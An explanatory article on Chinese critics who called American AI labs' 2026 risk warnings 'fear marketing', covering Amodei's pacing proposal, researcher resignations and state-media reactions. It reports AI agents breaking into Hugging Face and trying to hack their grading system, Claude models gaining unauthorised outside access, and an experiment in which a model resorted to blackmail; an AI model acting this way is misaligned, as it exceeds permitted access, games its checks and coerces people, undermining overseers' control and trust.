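# The Chinese critique of American AI risk warnings as "fear marketing", 2026

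## What did American AI companies warn of in September 2026, and what did Amodei propose?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly agreed that work on the most advanced AI should slow down because its dangers were growing faster than their ability to contain them. Chinese officials, state media, analysts and engineers responded that such warnings serve the companies that issue them. Some critics saw the warnings as a sales technique, some as an attempt to write the industry's rules, and others as a new way to keep China behind the United States. The commercial version of the accusation is called fear marketing, which means advertising a product's dangers to make it look powerful and so win customers, investors or influence.

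The companies at the centre of the dispute are frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, known as frontier models. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Much of the talk about such companies is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary by speaker. Superintelligence would exceed people across that range. The gravest warnings concern loss of control, when people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system.

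### From the Hugging Face incident to Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system grading their performance, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Unease was already widespread inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later used the same verb in the title of his September essay. In a June essay, he had written that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier models endanger cybersecurity, and that serious risks from AI acting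 autonomously might not be far off.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long initial stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing toward a superintelligence that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a second post, in which Coxon anticipated the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it might kill all of humanity before the decade ends, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers in fact choose milder words for the press to sound sensible.

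The posts reached far beyond the industry. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put their audience at 100 million people. Mok's copy of the first post shows 172 million views, although X counts views, not readers. Mills (2026) interviewed Coxon for *Scoop* and reported that he gave up his equity to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. The lost equity makes it hard to believe that Coxon himself had a sales motive, but it is not evidence about the executives who stayed.

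Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts but admitted that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) centres on that admission, which would be unusual in an advertisement. The percentage is weaker evidence. Mok points out that even the best-placed experts must rely on subjective estimates over arbitrary periods, and that such numbers mostly reinforce the opinions people already hold.

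### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei published his essay on his personal website on Saturday 12 September. Its central demand is that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

This reversed Amodei's position of January 2026, when he already described AI as an existential risk but held that slowing it down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on without restraint while democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) compares the two positions. Amodei had also seen little sense in the pause proposals of 2023, and asked at the time what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by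 experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two, if the companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become better at building the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. Amodei argues that, if left unchecked, the process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

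Amodei's other ground is the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small and nobody was hurt, but he fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he wants every frontier lab to act as if this one had happened to it, rather than treat it as one competitor's failure.

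The evidence for these two grounds is uneven. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident and published an account of it. The acceleration took place inside the companies, and Amodei supports his claim about it with links to publications by OpenAI and Anthropic. He describes his forecast of six to twelve months as a worry. A sceptical reader has to take much of this on trust, and Amodei's first proposal is meant to reduce that reliance.

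He also foresaw part of the reaction. He writes that Anthropic's work on risk and its support for regulation have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape rules to serve their own interests. These charges were all familiar in the United States before any Chinese critic made them.

### The three steps

By "pacing", Amodei means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow. He says companies would keep training models and technical progress would continue; "Progress will still seem fast," he writes. He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each advance, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, the first involving single companies, the second democratic countries, and the third the whole world. He adds that the steps need not follow strictly in that order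 and that some may prove much harder than others.

Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in each frontier lab. A team from a body such as METR would have ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, since tests of a finished model can miss what went wrong during training. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee.

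Anthropic already publishes model cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages. Amodei concedes that these are not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, without waiting for rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Puel describes this as the first time a lab had bound itself to unilateral measures, but considers the measures modest. That assessment seems fair, since evaluators can verify a slowdown but do not themselves slow development.

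**Democratic coordination.** Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the part of the proposal that would actually slow AI development. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. He presumably means competition law, which can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

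The summary of the plan contains no figure for the limit and no unit in which to measure it. The word "unchecked" suggests a conditional rule, under which a company could advance once evaluators had confirmed its safeguards. Amodei took up legislation in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles:

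- requirements for risk assessment
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators with employee-like access
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier in general

In the sequel, Amodei also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build the technology and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that things will turn out well if everyone does the job properly.

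**Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei now treats that difficulty as a problem to work on while slowing down, though in January he had treated it as a reason not to slow down at all.

### The terms concerning China

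A company that slows down can lose its place to one that does not, and Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. He writes that any slowdown in the democracies must be "limited by the lead" that their companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies were a year ahead, for example, they could slow down by up to a year before Chinese projects that showed no such restraint overtook them.

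*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei explains what he fears from a Chinese lead. He agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that such a lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He says projects associated with the Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided these risks, in his view, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

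Shultz (2026) goes through Amodei's requests in a hostile commentary, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei wants the United States not to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to China. American export controls limit sales of advanced chips and this equipment to China. Amodei also wants AI companies to strengthen their security, and a crackdown on "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries".

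Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, explains that the practice is fairly common in the industry. The Trump administration and some frontier labs object to copying on an industrial scale against the wishes of the company that built the original. Anthropic had accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of doing this. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most Anthropic and OpenAI models, and then made it an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. A free rival of that quality is a commercial problem for a company that sells access to its models, whether or not the security argument is sound.

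None of these requests was new in September. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic had urged Washington two months earlier to tighten export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap fast through unauthorised distillation. An earlier Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 describes a future in which American policymakers leave loopholes in China's access to computing power, and Chinese firms catch up with the frontier or pass it. Amodei added the slowdown to a China policy he already held. On his budget reasoning, the two fit together because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. Critics dispute whether the real aim is safety or American advantage.

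The plan includes cooperation with Beijing, but only in a limited way at first. In an interview with CBS News after the essay appeared, Amodei described his position on China as hawkish. According to Shultz, the one agreement Amodei thought the two countries could probably reach was a treaty against using AI to produce weapons for bioterrorism.

### How rivals and the president replied

Three of Amodei's most prominent competitors endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, according to an hour-by-hour account from the news site Axios that Mok reproduces. The first was Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly known as xAI. About an hour after publication, he replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment. He had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

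Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further that afternoon. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and wrote that it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised that "we will do the same" on independent evaluators with employee-like access, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes in full. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Within days, the company disclosed six more examples of "concerning" behaviour by its models and published a framework for reporting such cases. Shultz found several convenient exceptions in the framework.

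Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, replied in the evening. He thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", said that the details needed working through, and cited his company's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body. He did not promise to admit evaluators. Only Altman's reply included a commitment about access that an outsider could later check. None of the three said how much his company would slow down.

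Mok thought these endorsements came so quickly that they looked almost coordinated. He did not conclude that the fear was false, but he warned against overlooking the competitive, financial and political interests of the men who voiced it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the criticism of commercial racing and questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially since Anthropic, then preparing its share offering, was winning the race.

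On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That left much of Amodei's plan without the government support it needed. Companies can admit evaluators on their own, but American companies need government support to coordinate where the law stands in the way, and only governments can negotiate with Beijing. Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit the following week, and Altman was reportedly going to the state dinner.

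## Who in China dismissed the warnings, and what did each accuse the companies of?

On 14 September, the day Trump called the fears a hoax, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for comment at its regular press conference. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower frontier development over the weekend, and that Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. According to the official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo replied that AI was a consequential technology for the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI and served no one's interest.

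Guo named no company or person, and he did not mention sales, shares or the proposed slowdown. He also did not say whether the fear he objected to was fear of AI or fear of China. The Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) took him to mean fear of China. So, apparently, did the state-backed newspaper Global Times, which repeated his words that night in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). This reading is likelier, because "confrontation" and "vicious competition" answer the second half of the question much better than the first. If this is right, the most official Chinese reply did not dismiss the danger of AI.

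Other critics made more specific accusations, which differed from one another. Fearmongering means spreading alarm for any reason, while fear marketing means doing so for commercial gain. Some analysts accused the companies of rule-setting, a form of regulatory capture in which they seek safety rules that their rivals would struggle to meet. Others saw a "Cold War playbook" that mainly benefits the United States at China's expense. Of these charges, fear marketing comes closest to denying the danger, because a seller has reason to exaggerate. The rule-setting and "Cold War playbook" charges could both be true even if the danger is entirely real.

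### A comment the commerce ministry did not make about the essay

Stan (2026) wrote in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, on the technology site The Next Web, that a second Chinese ministry, the commerce ministry, had called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". She cited an article in the Global Times.

That article, the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), gives a different account. The ministry spoke "just days before" Amodei published, in response to American allegations that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale. It said the allegations had no basis in fact or law. Its remark was therefore about distillation, not Amodei's essay, which had not yet appeared. Stan's headline has a similar problem, because it attributes a newspaper's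 phrase, "Cold War script", to "Beijing".

### The "Cold War playbook"

The Global Times published a short commentary on 13 September, the day before Guo spoke, in much harsher language than Guo used. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, called the commentary an editorial and translated its central phrase as "Cold War playbook". The Chinese word translated as "playbook", 剧本, means a script for a play or film. Beijing Daily (北京日报) reposted the full text as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), or "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script".

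The commentary opens by likening Amodei's proposal to a campaign against "involution", a popular Chinese word for exhausting competition from which nobody gains. It then argues that he wants to cut off China's supplies first, so that the gap widens, and only afterwards negotiate a joint slowdown on American conditions. As proof, it lists his requests on chips, distillation and security against theft. It concludes that the true aim is to restrain Chinese AI through technical barriers and a monopoly over the rules, and to shut China out of global AI governance.

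The newspaper never accuses Anthropic of trying to sell anything. It accepts that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and the danger of losing control, and calls them a problem for all of humanity. It argues against Amodei that a world that excludes China would face a higher risk of losing control.

Hu Xijin (胡锡进, 2026), a former editor of the Global Times and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, went further that evening in *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* ("The US side is straining to suffocate China, and has suddenly got a stitch itself"). He wrote that Amodei had run into a problem he could not solve: AI was becoming self-aware and showing signs of betraying people. Hu denied that Amodei had suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility to humanity.

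Hu pictures American AI as an enormous brain with a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and practical uses. He compares it to a narcissist who never leaves the house and makes trouble out of boredom, while Chinese AI, he says, has useful work to do in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. He describes the Hugging Face incident at length but offers no evidence that the agents were self-aware, and Amodei's argument does not require them to be. Hu also accuses Washington of trying to hold China back. But he thinks American AI is already turning on its makers, so he can hardly regard the warnings as advertising.

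### The analysts in the Global Times

The Global Times article that Stan cited appeared just after midnight on 14 September. Its reporters counted twelve mentions of China in Amodei's essay and interviewed three Chinese experts, who each had a different complaint.

Xiang Ligang, a longtime observer of telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's language "inappropriate," "groundless" and "hostile." He thought the essay contradicted itself because Amodei concedes that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation but proposes restrictions meant to widen the American lead. The newspaper's own commentary had treated the concession and the proposed restrictions as a deliberate sequence.

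Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, argued that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his own company, because Chinese open models now compete with Anthropic on cost, performance and the loyalty of developers worldwide. On this account, Anthropic gains from the measures against China, and frightening people about AI is incidental.

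Liu Shaoshan came much closer to accusing the companies of fear marketing. He directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society and, according to the newspaper, once worked with Amodei. Liu said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to present AI as more powerful, more mysterious and even more dangerous than it is. Once the public believes that a technology will decide the future of civilisation, he argued, its maker looks like "strategic infrastructure". This gives the company more influence over policy, raises barriers for new competitors and lifts its valuation.

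Liu's argument covers both marketing and rule-setting, but it rests on incentives. He cited no case in which Anthropic or OpenAI had overstated a danger, and he said that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously. The word "marketing" appears in the article only where its reporters cite Western media. They relayed a BBC account of Silicon Valley cynics who think AI companies hype their technology as a marketing ploy, and a line from The Atlantic about sceptics who see "an elaborate marketing pitch".

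The criticism in Chen's article, published late the same day, is mostly of Washington. Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, said fear of being overtaken by China was pushing safety and long-term risk out of American policy. He said AI governance should not be used to lock in existing technological advantages. Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst, said the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress.

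Trump's refusal to slow down prompted Xin's remarks. Within a day, the newspaper had criticised Amodei for the terms on which he wanted a slowdown and Trump for not wanting one. It objected to both men's determination to stay ahead of China. Chen also listed recent disclosures by the companies, including Anthropic's report of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. She presented the disclosures as signs that AI was beginning to exceed its developers' intended limits, and did not suggest that they were publicity.

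Four days later came a long investigation, the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Here the main charge is rule-setting. Its reporters concluded that the executives' real motive was to keep their dominance of the market, and they quoted four analysts:

- Zhang Xiaorong, director of the Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute in Beijing, said the leaders were converting a short-term technical lead into "lasting institutional barriers" and turning themselves from racers into rule-setters. He also thought the slowdown story suited the timing of Anthropic's share offering.
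- Liu Dian, an associate researcher at Fudan University's China Institute, argued that compulsory tests and outside audits would cost newcomers more than established companies.
- Wang Peng, an associate research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, called the affair a fight for the power to define the industry's rules worldwide.
- Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics, saw a wish to preserve American technological hegemony and clear away obstacles to global expansion.

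The newspaper supports these views with facts from the business press: the planned share offering, Anthropic's enormous contracts for computing power, and OpenAI's release of a new model in early September. It borrowed the term "regulatory capture" from David Sacks, a former White House AI official. The business facts show that the companies are still expanding while asking for restraint, but don't establish whether the warnings are false. The newspaper itself refers to "legitimate safety concerns" in its investigation.

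### Where the phrase "fear marketing" came from

None of the officials and analysts discussed so far used the words "fear marketing" (恐惧营销). The earliest traceable use in this dispute is in the headline *末日警告还是恐惧营销？* ("Doomsday warning or fear marketing?"), published on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) wrote the article, a review of the week's alarm, for Yicai, a Shanghai financial news outlet. She used the phrase only in the headline, as one of two possibilities in a question.

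Lü's story does not answer the question in its headline. It reports warnings from Coxon and Hubinger, both of Anthropic, and from two people at OpenAI, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of its non-profit arm, so the question covers both companies. Coxon's post had already raised the idea that the warning was a marketing stunt by denying it. The sceptic in the story is an American, Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US defence department, who attributed the worry to fear of data centres and of change.

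Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, came closest to an accusation when he asked what better way there was to create demand than to create a problem. But he was welcoming the growth of the cybersecurity market. Fan Yuan, chairman of the Chinese security company DBAPPSecurity, agreed with him. Fan treated the danger as real, and his company sells protection against it. Lü ends by saying that it no longer matters whose argument is more reasonable, because the industry needs enforceable rules. That conclusion fits poorly with a story about an advertising trick, and it is close to what Amodei would ask for the next day.

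The headline became blunter on social media. Sina Finance's (新浪财经) *末日警告还是恐惧营销？* ("Doomsday warning or fear marketing?", 2026), a short version of the same story from Yicai's newspaper, carries the hashtag "Is the AI safety issue fear marketing?" The hashtag omits the possibility that the warnings are sincere and extends the suspicion to AI safety as a whole, though it is still a question worded by an editor. In no traceable original does a named Chinese official, analyst or engineer accuse a particular company of 恐惧营销 (fear marketing). Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, reportedly called safety talk before AGI low-level, but that is a criticism of the subject rather than of any company's marketing.

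The idea is older than the headline, and much of it is American. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted in June that critics had "long accused Anthropic of 'doom marketing'". A version reached Yicai's pages on 31 July, after the Hugging Face incident, when it summarised one of its stories with the remark that safety incidents were becoming "packaging" for vendors who want to prove their models a generation ahead. After Amodei's essay, Chinese technology sites imported more of it:

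- On 14 September Phoenix's technology channel (凤凰网科技), in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), relayed a discussion among editors of the American site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, suggested that the warnings might work as an unintended display of capability, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents did not look like polished publicity.
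- On 19 September iFanr (爱范儿), in *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), passed on the American blogger Kevin Bass's claim that the circle around Anthropic helps to create alarm about AI and then receives the money and authority for dealing with it.

The fullest version in Chinese is *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?"), by a writer who signs as Sleepy. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished it from a WeChat account on 15 September. Sleepy argues that money is used to buy stories about AI and spread them through people who look independent, and that the resulting anxiety is turned into regulatory power, political capital and higher valuations.

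Most of Sleepy's evidence concerns campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, spent $8 million on advertisements for regulation. On the opposing side, Build American AI offered online creators $5,000 for each optimistic piece. Sleepy's evidence against Anthropic is Project Glasswing, which the article presents as a warning published together with a price list. Anthropic declared that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and offered twelve organisations, including Apple, paid access to the model at $125 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output.

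A second example, an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, supports the thesis less well. The researchers had deliberately removed every legitimate alternative, and they reported a rate of zero under normal conditions. By Sleepy's own account, headlines and short videos left out these qualifications, so the fault lay largely with the people who retold the result.

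### Earlier attacks on Anthropic

Chinese engineers were already annoyed with Amodei in early 2025, for a different reason. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, he responded with an essay in favour of export controls. *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, collected reactions from WeChat groups of engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts. One wrote that "Blowing out someone else’s candle won’t make yours shine any brighter." Another complained that American executives were now picking sides in politics.

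A third engineer wrote a full rebuttal, which circulated widely. He argued that DeepSeek had mostly pushed known techniques to their limits, and that any team with enough capital and skill could have done the same. He said export controls might delay Chinese teams for a while, but knowledge of how to build such models had already spread too widely for any country to monopolise it. The engineers, who spoke anonymously, objected to export controls and did not address Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI.

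Commercial motives became the main accusation in June 2026, when Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. The article attacked a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that Anthropic had published on 14 May. The reporters thought the paper looked more like a "public relations or lobbying document" than independent research. They accused Anthropic of trying to look superior by belittling Chinese models, get Washington to weaken its competitors, and secure government help with sales abroad. As evidence, they cited job advertisements for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year and a price comparison in which Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. Their accusation was that Anthropic promoted itself by stressing China's weakness, rather than the dangers of AI.

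A week later an AI governance centre at Fudan University addressed the warnings themselves in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which discussed Anthropic's June call for a pause alongside the confidential share-offering papers the company had reportedly filed a few days before. In July two commentators returned to the subject of China and the American lead. Writing in Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026), in *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), accused the US government of using "safety" as a pretext to restrict foreigners' access to the country's best models. In June the government had briefly barred all foreign users from two Anthropic models. Hu Xijin's July column, *美国的科学叛徒们惊叫“狼来了”，煽动白宫封杀中国AI奇兵* (2026), accused Anthropic and OpenAI of crying wolf to protect their profits, about Kimi K3 and other cheap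 Chinese models rather than superintelligence.

### How far the critics speak for the state

Only Guo spoke for the Chinese government. The Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's central newspaper, and its writers have to stay within what the Party allows. But it is a tabloid with a nationalist readership and is often cruder than the diplomats, so its commentary shows that an opinion is acceptable, not that the state has adopted it. The repost by Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the capital's Party committee, suggests the opinion was welcome. Science and Technology Daily is closer to the government than the Global Times, because the science ministry supervises it.

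Yicai is part of a state-owned media group in Shanghai but does ordinary business reporting. Huxiu, iFanr and Phoenix's website are commercial. All four are subject to censorship, so the authorities tolerated the charge that the warnings were marketing, but this doesn't show that they ordered it. These commercial outlets make the charge most explicitly, and Guo's answer doesn't make it at all.

It is harder to tell how independent the academics are, because they work at public institutions and the Global Times chose whom to quote. In the investigation of 18 September, Wang Peng argues that nobody can shut China out any longer, because no country supplies AI to the world on a larger scale or more openly. The newspaper's commentary of 13 September makes the same point in nearly the same words, so the two are hardly independent sources.

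| Speaker | Date (2026) | Accusation | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily | 10 June | Lobbying against Chinese rivals for commercial gain | Job advertisements, price comparison |
| Lü, Yicai headline | 11 September | Fear marketing, posed as a question | None |
| Global Times commentary | 13 September | Cold War playbook against China | Amodei's requests on chips, distillation and theft of weights |
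| Hu Xijin | 13 September | American failure to control AI, and containment of China | Hugging Face incident, remarks by US officials |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | 14 September | Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition | None |
| Xiang Ligang | 14 September | Hostility to China and self-contradiction | Amodei's essay |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | 14 September | Protecting Anthropic from competitors | Progress of Chinese open models |
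| Liu Shaoshan, Shenzhen | 14 September | Exaggerating AI's power and danger to gain influence and value | Argument from incentives |
| Xin Qiang, Fudan | 14 September | American use of AI governance to lock in a lead | Washington's focus on China |
| Sleepy, on Huxiu | 15 September | Turning public anxiety into power and profit | Glasswing prices, paid campaigns |
| Zhang Xiaorong, Liu Dian and Wang Peng | 18 September | Rule-setting by the market leaders | Share offering, computing contracts, cost of audits |
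| Liang Huaixin | 18 September | Preserving American hegemony | Amodei's requests concerning China |

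## Were the warnings timed to sell shares and products?

Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that a company makes its product look powerful by calling it dangerous, and that customers and investors pay more for something they think is powerful. Zhang Xiaorong, the Beijing technology analyst, added that a company that has also called for a slowdown can present weaker growth as restraint. These claims are plausible, but most of the critics' evidence did not address them. In its investigation of 18 September, the Global Times relied on the date of Amodei's essay, the size of Anthropic's computing contracts, and the fact that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stopped work.

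### The day after the Reuters report

The newspaper wrote that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Reuters disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The dates are correct. The Reuters report, which ran in Singapore as The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic's mega IPO, sources say* (2026), came out on the evening of 11 September in the United States, and Amodei published at ten the next morning. But the plan had already been reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades*, had given both figures on 22 August. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The new information in the Reuters report was that the chip-maker Nvidia might invest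 up to $10 billion.

Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. There is no sign that the company chose the date of the report.

Anthropic's finances were also in the news for most of the year. It raised about $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, according to TMTPost (钛媒体), in *AI下半场，Anthropic、DeepSeek与智谱屯粮备战* ("AI's second half: Anthropic, DeepSeek and Zhipu stockpile for battle"). The draft papers followed in June, the valuation reports in August, the public filing in October and the listing in November. An essay published on almost any date in that period would have appeared within weeks of some financial news. The TMTPost article, published on 15 September, covers three companies that were all raising capital that month, two of them Chinese. If talking about AI risk while raising money discredits the speaker, that would apply to Zhipu as well.

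The essay's timing is evidence of self-interest only to the extent that a self-interested author was more likely than a sincere one to publish then. Suppose a self-interested chief executive had a 60% chance of publishing such an essay in mid-September, and a sincere one had a 50% chance. The ratio is 1.2, so a reader who starts from even odds should end at about 55% for self-interest. These numbers are invented, but the sincere author's probability can hardly be very low, because events gave a sincere author reasons to publish then too. Coxon had resigned four days earlier, METR had published its account of the Hugging Face incident in late August, and Trump was to meet Xi the following week.

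The share sale also does little to explain why the other executives agreed. Musk's SpaceX had gone public in June, and Hassabis works for Alphabet, which has been listed for two decades. Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, but he gave up less than it seemed, because Stanciuc had reported in August that the company was expected to list in 2027. Musk had a different commercial interest, since Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing, by the Global Times' own figures.

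Better evidence would come from situations where sincerity and self-interest lead to different behaviour. A sincere company would sometimes accept costs that its rivals avoid, and would repeat its warnings to people they might scare off. A company that used fear as advertising would warn most when it was selling and stop once restraint became expensive. In his November sequel, Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear to sell Claude, though he could still have chosen when to voice it.

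### Did the alarm raise Anthropic's price?

Researchers could test Liu's claim that alarm raises a company's valuation. They could compare share prices before and after warnings, or show buyers the same product with and without a warning and ask what they would pay. Neither Liu nor anyone else in the Global Times articles cites such a study. The website The State of AI asserts that existential risk has "worked as product differentiation" for Anthropic, but this is an opinion rather than a measured result.

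Some business journalists expected the opposite effect, though they too were guessing. Two days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" for a share offering. In June, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

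Press reports followed the expected price through the year. *Anthropic’s value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom* (Kitson, 2026) covered informal trading in the week after the essay, and *Anthropic files for IPO, eyes up to $100 billion* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gave the range on the day of the public filing. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that 980 million shares sold at $83 each and gained 17% by the close of the first day.

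| Date (2026) | Money raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May, private funding round | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| 22 August, press reports | About $100 billion | At least $2 trillion in backers' models |
| 11 September, Reuters | Up to $100 billion | About $2 trillion |
| 18 September, informal trading | – | Above $2 trillion |
| 26 October, public filing | Up to $100 billion | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion |
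| 19 November, listing | About $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $1.75 trillion at the close |
| 4 December, share price | – | About $2.2 trillion |

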